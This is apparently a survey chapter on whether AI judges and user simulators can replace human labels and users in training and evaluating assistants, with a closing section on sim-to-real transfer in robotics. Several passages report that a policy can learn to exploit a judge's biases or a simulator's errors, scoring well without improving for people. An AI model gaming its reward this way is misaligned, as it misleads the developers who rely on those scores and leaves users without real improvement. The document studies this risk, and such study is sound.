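A judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges cannot reach a correlation of 0.9. Suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets 100 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate also makes at least 100 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 correct ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. In this case r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

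If the assistant gets only 10 questions wrong and the judge also makes 10 mistakes, the factor rises to 1.98. Dorner and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed 2 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the assistant. Even an accurate judge can't raise the factor above 2 if the assistant is just as accurate, because there are then fewer failures to find and the judge makes just as many mistakes.

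A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the assistant can save more. If it makes a quarter as many, the limit rises to 8. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a weak one. For the newest models, which people most want to measure, the available judges are often older or no better.

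Dorner and colleagues then calculated the factor on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's answers. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor somewhat, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

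They also used MT-Bench, where experts compare chat responses, and had GPT-4 take the experts' place. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it, because AI judges on this benchmark agree with experts only about 85% of the time. If each side wins half the contests and the judge errs equally in both directions, that rate gives a correlation of 0.7 and a factor of 1.96. All of these models are now old, but the limit depends only on how good the judge is relative to the model it judges.

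One way around the limit is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the model's failure rate, and uses the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. This reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. When answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were fewest. Squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many human labels, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for them.

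Adding a poor AI judge can make an estimate of a model's failure rate less accurate than human labels alone. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that rate is below a chosen limit. It uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often the judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms. If the limit is 25% and a developer has 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, the human labels alone give a typical error of 4.3 points. By the paper's formula, adding a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers reduces the error to 3.8 points, but one that flags 80% of failures and 20% of good answers raises it to 6.7 points.

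Nearly all of the remaining error comes from using only 100 human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. If the developer knew those rates exactly, the typical error with the better judge would fall to 0.6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered inference often makes better use of the same labels, but they prefer their test because it also shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

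### High agreement, wrong ranking

An AI judge can rank models in the wrong order even when it has a high rate of agreement with people, which developers often cite to justify using it. For example, a judge might answer 84 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right and 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right and 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 96, because it matches the judge on those 84 questions and on the 12 that both get wrong. B is more accurate but scores only 90, because it loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

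The example is extreme, but the effect also occurs in practice. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to supply the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of the top ten models changed considerably, even though the judge was right 79% of the time.

A judge that agrees with humans at a rate of a can overrate one model by as much as 1 − a and underrate another by the same amount. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be right only if they differ by more than 2(1 − a), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. To guarantee the right order for models that differ by 2 points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. These are worst cases, and a judge whose errors affect all models equally would rank them correctly, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are equal.

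High agreement doesn't guarantee that you'll need fewer human labels either. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves 90% of its answers at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time. The judge's average approval rate matches the assistant's accuracy, but its verdict on any one answer gives no information about whether that answer is right.

### How many people is a model worth?

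An AI judge predicts people's preferences, much as a language model does when it answers a survey on their behalf. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) compares such a model to a call centre with a fixed staff drawn from the public, where each simulated answer comes from a random member of staff. Calling a million times reveals the staff's average opinion, but that may still differ from the public's.

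To estimate how many people the model can stand in for, Huang and colleagues took questions with known human answers and calculated a margin of error around the average of k simulated answers. When k is small, the margin is wide and usually contains the human average. As k grows, the margin shrinks around the model's average and starts to miss the human one. If 40% of people say yes but 60% of simulated answers do, for example, it misses by the time k reaches about 18. They looked for the largest k at which the margins still covered the human average on nearly all questions, then divided it by 2 because they had deliberately widened the margins.

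On 385 questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4o could stand in for about 58 respondents, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils of different backgrounds would, every model could stand in for only around 20 or fewer. The newest of the eight was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a break-even count of 58 corresponds to a bias of about 6.6 percentage points, and a count of 20 to about 11 points. A survey of 1,000 real people has a typical error of 1.6 points, and these models could not match that however many answers they simulated. But they are good value for a rough first impression of a hundred different questions, because they can match the accuracy of 58 real respondents on each one at almost no cost.

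A later test found that even this may be no better than ordinary statistics. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on how closely their survey answers resembled real ones. The best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical method fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. The test supports using models in a pilot study to predict the direction of an effect, but not to replace a human sample.

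### Measuring a model and training one

The factor of two comes from a theorem about how precisely a developer can estimate one average for a model, such as its share of correct answers. Training uses labels to decide which responses to make more probable, and a reward model can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, which the estimators in the theorem can't do. So there is no proof that AI feedback can at most halve the number of human labels needed for training. The results of Lee and colleagues count against such a limit, since policies improved without any human comparisons on the task, even when the judge was no larger than the policy.

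The survey results suggest why AI labels can work so well in training. Most pairs in a preference dataset get only one human choice. If 60% of people prefer response A, a single person's choice estimates that share with a typical error of 49 points, so a judge that is off by 10 points is much more accurate. But a reward model pools many similar pairs, so the break-even count applies here too. If the judge has a 10-point bias on all of those pairs, about 24 human choices are as accurate as the judge, and a larger number is more accurate.

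AI labels should therefore help most where human labels are scarce and the judge's errors vary from pair to pair. They are riskier where the judge has consistent biases. Dorner and colleagues list several found by other researchers, including preferences for longer answers, for lists and for the judge's own writing. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to exploit these biases. A few human labels could also help correct them during training. According to the statistical review, researchers in 2026 proved that a large set of biased AI labels and a small set of good human labels can together recover human preferences under certain conditions.

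However, the limits on measurement still apply in full when developers want to know whether the trained policy is better for people. Lee and colleagues and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues both used human raters to test this, even though they had trained with AI labels. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 human choices. Using a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time, like those on MT-Bench, would reduce the number of human choices to about 1,200.

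## Can a model stand in for the human user during training?

An AI judge rates the assistant's responses, but training on whole conversations also requires someone to write the user's replies. One training run can take about 100,000 conversations, so developers often use a user simulator, a model that plays the human side.

### Why the assistant needs someone to talk to

Developers can also train on recorded conversations. They show the assistant a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next response and have a judge score that response. But the recording can't show how the user would have reacted to the new response, because the user's next message answered a different one. Suppose someone asks for a blog post about learning Spanish. The best reply may be to ask who will read it, but a judge who sees only that reply may prefer a finished draft, because the question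 helps only after the user has answered it.

With a simulator, the conversation can continue. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the user's messages and a₁, a₂ and so on are the assistant's responses, the probability of a whole conversation is

P(u₁) × P(a₁ given u₁) × P(u₂ given u₁, a₁) × P(a₂ given u₁, a₁, u₂) × …

Training changes only the assistant's factors, those for a₁, a₂ and so on. The simulator supplies the others, so for the training algorithm it is part of the environment, like the physics engine in a robot simulation. It therefore determines which situations the assistant practises in. If simulated users always reply politely and in full sentences, the assistant gets no practice with a user who types "no, shorter".

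### Same training, different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant and varied only the simulator. Each conversation was based on one from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with OpenAI's models. The simulator received a one-line summary of what the WildChat user had wanted, while the assistant had to work this out from the messages. After at most five exchanges, two judge models scored the conversation, and the assistant was trained on their average score.

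All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players, prompted to act as a user, be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth to predict what real WildChat users wrote next and when they stopped writing.

They first compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data. Each assistant wrote the last response in every conversation, and three other models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant won a conversation if its response met more requirements than its opponent's.

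| Simulator used in training | First message | Later messages | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | Model | Model acting as a user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | Real user | Model acting as a user | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | Real user | Model acting as, for example, an impatient user | 61.3% | 57.7% |
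| Fine-tuned simulator | Real user | Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Each row reports a single training run, but the order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

Then 283 people tried the assistants. Each picked a writing task, such as a blog post about taking up a new language, and worked on it with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they chose the better response, and the conversation continued from there. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of the choices against the untrained one, so its training brought no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. These figures have margins of about 4 points. Participants often described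 the simulator-trained assistant's writing as personal and natural, though some found it too long.

However, the human study doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator started with a real person's message, whereas the basic role-player wrote its own. On WildBench, real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points separating the assistants trained with these two simulators. Personas added another 1.1 points, and the fine-tuned simulator's assistant scored 3.8 points above that. People didn't try the assistants trained with a role-player that was given real openings or personas, so their preference for the fine-tuned simulator's assistant may partly reflect better first messages in training.

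Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't help. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the personas with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of the time against the untrained one, not significantly different from the 61.3% with the original model. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. The researchers suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but not more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely. That explanation fits the results only loosely, because the simulators' ability to predict real messages improved more from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 14 to 32 billion, but nearly all the benefit to the assistant came from the increase to 32 billion.

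The benefit of the fine-tuned simulator also depended on the kind of task. The assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements for creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 10.2 points more for editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, and training with more realistic users doesn't make an assistant better at finding it. The people in the study did only writing tasks, so the study can't show whether they would notice an improvement in other kinds of task.

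### High scores against an easy partner

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators that it hadn't trained with. They included a second fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows:

| Simulator used in training | Tested with the basic role-player | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Tested with the second fine-tuned simulator |
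|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

A developer who trained and tested with the basic role-player would have seen the score rise by 20 points, to almost the same level as with the fine-tuned simulator, but people saw no improvement. The difference between the assistants only appeared when they talked to a less cooperative simulator, and in a separate comparison it grew as conversations got longer. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a useful check before paying for a human study, but it can't replace one, since even the assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators. The same judges were also used in training, so the assistants may have learned what those judges rate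 highly.

The researchers also trained an assistant on the recorded WildChat conversations, one response at a time, with no simulator. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained with role-players and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons against it. WildBench suits this kind of training because it also tests single responses to recorded conversations. In conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. But people never compared these two assistants. The study doesn't show whether building a simulator is worth the effort for a developer who has good records of real conversations.

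### Customers who are too easy to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from people. The title borrows a robotics term for the loss of performance when a system leaves the simulator. The study used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent looks up bookings or orders in a database and has to follow company policy. A model normally plays the customer, but the study had 451 people do so in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

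They combined the results into the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores compare behaviour: style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to problems. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds on easier and harder tasks, and the sixth compares customers' ratings of the agent. If M is how often a model does something and H is how often people do it, the score for that behaviour is

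100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one side ever does it. For GPT-4o, some of the average rates give these scores:

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

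Even two groups of people don't behave identically. Zhou and colleagues had three groups do the same tasks, and comparing the groups with one another gave an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at once. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested starting with a different booking. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its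 success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

Simulated customers also gave inflated ratings. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, didn't match people's judgments either. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known faults in some tasks may explain part of this mismatch.

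Better instructions don't easily fix such behaviour. In a small test with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. As intended, the share of its messages with polite expressions fell, from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search engines, reports a similar problem. Simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Rewriting the prompt changed such averages, but a program could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, and only changing the model's parameters closed the gap.

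Simulators may be more convincing in some domains. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. Perhaps the code determines so much of what a user needs to say that it leaves less room for personality. But people may miss differences that affect an assistant's training.

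### Realistic or useful?

One of the 31 simulators was UserLM-8B, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. Suh and colleagues used the same method for their fine-tuned simulator, the most useful of the four. Yet UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the index, well below ordinary models such as GPT-4o, which scored 71.2.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. WildChat users mostly had open-ended requests and could say what they liked. A customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions about names, order numbers and conditions, and UserLM-8B had never learned to do this. It included nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble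 with instructions rather than to their being difficult in the way real users are. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on WildChat would fit τ-bench badly, because it has learned to work from a short statement of the user's goal rather than from thousands of words of context.

The studies also measure different things. The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people on average, and it includes a survey that UserLM-8B wasn't trained to fill in. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any assistants, so their results don't show which simulator would have produced the best one. Suh and colleagues did measure this. They also checked nine measures of resemblance, and only some ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as the assistants' results. Similarity in message length and meaning did, but similarity in word length and capitalisation didn't. An average over many measures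 can hide the ones that matter for training. For example, UserLM-8B did poorly on style but scored 80.0 for its reactions to problems, higher than GPT-4o's 72.4.

One of the more informative measures was whether the simulator stops when a real user would. Role-players almost never ended the conversation, whereas the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped at the right point. An assistant that practises only with users who never leave can't learn what drives them away. The User-Sim Index doesn't measure this directly, and its human customers were also acting and had to pursue a goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises simulations of this kind because they fix the customer's willingness to buy from the start, while a real shopper may decide not to buy anything.

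The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. A simulator fine-tuned on real conversations can help an assistant with similar conversations even if it imitates customers poorly. Neither study tested whether the index predicts usefulness, which would require training customer service agents against simulators with high and low scores and then testing the agents with real customers.

### Training simulators to be more human

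Simulators can learn from written criticism as well as by imitating recorded messages. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with such criticism to train DITTO, a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, DITTO writes a response, and a judge model scores it and explains what was unconvincing, for instance that DITTO sounded too theatrical when playing a seller. DITTO then writes a second version with the criticism in its prompt. Training makes the better-scoring versions more probable, so that DITTO later needs no criticism.

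Sun and colleagues trained DITTO on 10,240 examples from ten tasks. In two of the tasks, the model plays the user of an assistant; the others include playing characters from novels and predicting a pupil's mistakes in mathematics. DITTO's average score rose from 0.533 before training to 0.726, compared with 0.663 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. On one of the two user tasks, it scored 0.930, against 0.575 for GPT-5.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning with scores alone raised the average to 0.678, so about three quarters of the improvement came from training on the tasks and the rest from the written criticism.

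It is hard to tell how much more human DITTO became, because the researchers used the same small model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge in nearly all their experiments. DITTO may partly have learned to produce what that model rates as human. The main experiments also don't include real people or an assistant trained against DITTO. Both are needed because an assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' basic role-player scored very well with that simulator but no better with people.

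In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) instead had the simulator write a private assessment of the assistant's last response before each message, with a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether to criticise, praise or carry on. A user who rephrases a request may be dissatisfied without saying so, and the rating can capture this. They report that assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained with a separate judge, and needed less than half the computing power.

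The simulated user and the simulated judge are then the same model, so an error in one role can carry over to the other. The simulator learned its messages from real WildChat users, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro invented the users' private assessments from the conversations, because the users had not recorded any. On a test set whose assessments also came from Gemini, the largest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with Gemini's, only slightly above the 0.42 of an untrained role-playing model of the same size. The researchers also report better agreement with ratings from real users, which is the more important test.

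For a simulated user, having realistic preferences can matter as much as writing realistically. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4o played the user of a writing assistant that had to infer the user's preferred style. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that repeating the experiment with people gave very different results, partly because people often settled for text that was good enough.

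### The human conversations behind the simulator

The simulator that produced the better assistant needed a lot of human data. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned it on 268,636 real conversations, more than the 162,000 comparisons Anthropic collected for its early assistant. In a single training run, the assistant had about 100,000 conversations with the simulator, or one for every 2.7 real conversations used to train the simulator.

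But these conversations are much cheaper than comparisons. The WildChat users were getting help with their own tasks, and nobody had to pay them to judge responses. A company with a popular assistant collects such records every day, if its users allow it. Developers can also use one simulator to train many assistants. Naous and colleagues trained their simulator on 129,897 conversations, about half as many, after stricter filtering. Neither study measured how the assistant's quality changes with the number of conversations used to train the simulator, so they don't establish the minimum needed.

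Some of the human data also has to be new. The WildChat users in the main training set were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As an assistant improves, it writes responses unlike any those users saw, and the simulator has to predict how people would react to them. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suh and colleagues suggest keeping simulated conversations short and starting them from various points in real ones, so that errors have less time to build up. However, short conversations also give the assistant less chance to learn that an early question can help later. Suh and colleagues also suggest periodically releasing the improved assistant to real users and retraining the simulator on what those users write.

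## What has robotics shown about replacing real experience with simulation?

Robotics ought to be one of the easier fields in which to replace real experience with simulation, because a physics simulator can start from known equations of motion, whereas a user simulator has to learn from records of real people. Robots also need simulation more than language assistants do, because their mistakes in practice can damage the robot or hurt someone rather than just waste computing time. Simulation has worked well for walking and flying. Handling objects has been much harder, although a 2026 experiment has weakened the common view that robots can't learn it without real robot data.

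### From the simulator to the robot

A robot's policy takes in sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and sends commands to the motors many times a second. To train it in simulation, developers build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings. The simulator calculates how each command changes the scene and produces the sensor readings the robot would get, which the policy uses to choose its next command.

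The policy can learn in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward that a program computes from the simulated scene, or by imitating demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Developers then copy the trained policy onto the real robot. If it works there without training on any real robot data, they call this zero-shot transfer.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots would gather more than five months of experience in an hour.

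Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap between the simulator and the world. The reality gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what really happens, in both the robot's movements and its sensor readings. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that keeps correcting its own errors can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is crude. Another policy may exploit a tiny fault in the simulator, score highly there and fail on the hardware. A small performance gap isn't enough by itself, since a policy that fails both in the simulator and on the hardware has no gap.

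### Where simulated physics goes wrong

Many of a simulator's worst errors occur where objects touch. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and they can stick, slip and separate within a single movement. Simulators usually reduce this behavior to a few contact points and a simple friction rule to save computing time.

Suppose a gripper lifts a glass by squeezing it between two fingers. To stop it from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

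F = mg / (2μ)

where m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram glass and a simulated μ of 0.5, the minimum is 2.9 newtons, and the policy might learn to press with 3.5. If the real glass is wet and μ is only 0.3, it takes 4.9 newtons to hold it, so the robot drops it. The policy never dropped a glass this way in training, so it never learned to press harder.

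Soft materials cause other errors, because most robot simulators treat all objects as perfectly rigid, while real cloth folds, cables bend and the robot's own arm flexes under a load. Camera delays also cause errors. If an image arrives a twentieth of a second late, a hand moving at half a metre per second is already 2.5 centimetres from where the image shows it. Real cameras also produce noise and glare that rendered images don't fully reproduce.

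Some simulator errors appear only after a while. A battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which reduces the force the motors can deliver, and few simulators model this. Joints wear out, and small numerical errors add up over a long task. When a task involves people, simulators usually give them fixed movements and simple reactions, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Narrowing the gap or training around it

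One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, which roboticists call domain randomization. If the glass's friction coefficient varies between 0.2 and 0.8 between attempts, the policy has to work in the slipperiest case. A fixed grip would then need a force of at least 7.4 newtons, which is also enough to hold the wet glass. OpenAI used this approach to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, without training the policy on any real data.

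A drawback of randomization is that a grip firm enough for every glass may crush a paper cup. A better policy would tighten its grip when the glass slips, but it needs sensors that can detect the slip in time. Choosing the right randomization ranges can also take a lot of human work, as Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*.

Engineers can instead fit the simulator to the real robot, a process called system identification. They send known commands to the robot, record how it moves, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the simulated robot moves the same way. This works well for the robot's own body, which changes slowly, but much less well for a kitchen full of objects, because each object would need its own measurements.

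Developers can also accept the simulator's errors and add real data to the training. In imitation learning, the policy then minimizes a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (average loss on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (average loss on real data)

The loss is the penalty for choosing actions that differ from the demonstrated ones, and α is the probability that the next training example comes from the simulator. At α = 1, the policy trains on simulated data alone. *HyperSim* (2026), a framework for teaching robots to handle objects, sets α just below 1, so that a little real data corrects a policy trained mostly in simulation.

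### Why walking transfers

Simulation has succeeded most clearly with legged robots and drones. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it for four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, recent controllers for two-legged robots, and racing drones that beat human champions. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, who is sceptical of simulation for most other purposes, agrees that it works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips.

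The most likely reason is that these robots touch very little. A drone touches only air, and a walking robot mostly touches the ground. Engineers can measure the robot once and use the same measurements everywhere. The ground varies mainly in slope, roughness and friction, which are easy to randomize. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because the next step can make up for a foot that lands a centimetre off.

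Walking also needs little human judgement. A program can check whether the robot stayed upright and moved at the requested speed, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge what counts as a good backflip. The amount of recorded data can also be small. Sawtell-Rickson (2026) reports in *The Scale of Robot Training* that the company Figure used about 1,000 hours of data, or about six weeks of experience, for System 0, which controls its humanoid robot's movements.

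A robot can still be unsafe even if what it learned in simulation transfers to hardware. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, considers making walking humanoids safe for people nearby an unsolved problem.

### Why hands are harder

Simulating a robot hand requires accurate physics for the objects it picks up as well as for the hand itself. Objects differ in shape, weight and surface, and a grasp depends on contact forces that simulators simplify. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulated manipulation can therefore look realistic in a video and still be physically wrong.

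The difficulty long predates modern machine learning. Brooks notes that researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years, and that by 1961 Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm at MIT that could pick up and stack blocks. A robot that clears a kitchen table can't rely on flat faces and known shapes, as a system that works on blocks can.

A policy also has fewer chances to recover from mistakes when handling objects than when walking. A walking robot can correct itself with another step within a second, but a robot can't recover a glass that has slipped out of its gripper. But a robot can usually try again after knocking over a tin, and developers can teach it to do so.

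### Handling objects without real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained policies to handle objects entirely on simulated robot data. A scripted planner, rather than a person, controlled the simulated robots in all 1.7 million demonstrations. It tried possible grasps, checked which were feasible and carried out the movement. When a grasp failed, it tried again, and the researchers kept these recoveries and gave them extra weight in training.

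The team relied heavily on variety. They drew from more than 200,000 indoor scenes and varied the lighting, textures, friction, joint damping and camera positions. They also added noise to the planner's movements so that the policy would learn how to recover after drifting off course.

They then tested the policies on real robot arms in four settings at two institutions. The task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, with 120 trials per policy. For comparison, they used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence:

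| Policy | Robot data used in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated only | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated only | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | More than 10,000 hours of real data | 39.2% |

With 120 trials, these figures have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. This lead is strong evidence that simulated data can teach a robot to handle everyday objects.

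MolmoBot's 40-point lead over π0.5 is weaker evidence that simulated data is better than real data, because the two policies also have different designs. MolmoBot-Pi0 was trained on the same simulated dataset as MolmoBot but has the design of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model. It led π0.5 by only 7 points, which is within the margin of error, so most of MolmoBot's lead disappears when the design changes. The cleanest comparison is between MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0, which have identical designs, and there the policy trained on simulated data did significantly better.

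MolmoBot also drew on real data of another kind, because it started from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model pretrained on a large collection of images and text. The researchers froze the part of the model that processes images, partly to keep it from adapting to the quirks of simulated images. The robot therefore needed simulation to learn how to move, but not to learn what objects such as mugs look like.

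The team ran smaller tests to find out which kind of variety matters, training policies just to pick up objects, with up to 50,000 demonstrations each. More demonstrations improved real performance predictably. With the number of demonstrations fixed, raising the number of object types from 10 to 100 helped in simulation, but the real robot's results soon stopped improving. Adding environments made little difference in simulation or on the real robot. The real results come from only 30 trials per policy, so differences of 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

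Doors were much harder. In simulation, a policy trained only for doors opened 77.7% of them. In the real world, it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults hampered those trials. The results are compatible with a true success rate for opening doors of 3% to 60%, but even 60% is below the simulated rate.

The training tasks also left out soft objects and delicate contact, which the simulator can't reproduce accurately, so folding laundry and plugging in cables are still open problems for this method. The researchers expect that robots in everyday use may also need data from the places where they work, including their own failures and times when a person had to step in.

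### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Most developers can use both simulated and real data. Maddukuri and colleagues tested mixtures on a robot arm and a humanoid, with three tasks each. People gave 50 real demonstrations of each arm task and 20 of each humanoid task. The researchers then added two kinds of simulated data. "Matched" data came from scenes built to resemble the real task, with the same goal and the same types of object. "General" data came from a wider range of simulated tasks, developed independently of the real ones. For the arm, these included less closely matched versions of the three real tasks.

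| Task | Real only | Real and matched | Real and general | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm: closing a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: moving a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid: moving a milk carton | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pouring a ball from a cup | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
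| Average | 45.3% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% |

These averages are calculated from the results of the six tasks. Maddukuri and colleagues report 81.1% for matched data and 76.8% for general data, but the second figure doesn't fit their task results. Both kinds of simulated data helped on every task, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The cabinet door task contributes a lot to the improvement, though. Without it, the full mixture raises the average from 52% to 80%, a gain of 27 points instead of 38.

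The simulated demonstrations also depended on people. For each arm task, people first gave 100 demonstrations in the matched simulator. A program then cut these into segments, adapted the segments to new object positions and rejoined them to produce 10,000 demonstrations. The policy with matched data therefore drew on 150 human demonstrations, while the policy with real data alone had 50. Some of the gain may come from this extra human work.

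It can't easily explain the humanoid's results. People added only 10 simulated demonstrations per task to the 20 real ones, and a program turned the 10 into 1,000. The average success rate still rose from 60% to 83%. A program can turn one simulated demonstration into a hundred because it can move the objects in the simulator and check whether the new movement succeeds, which is impossible with a recording of a real table.

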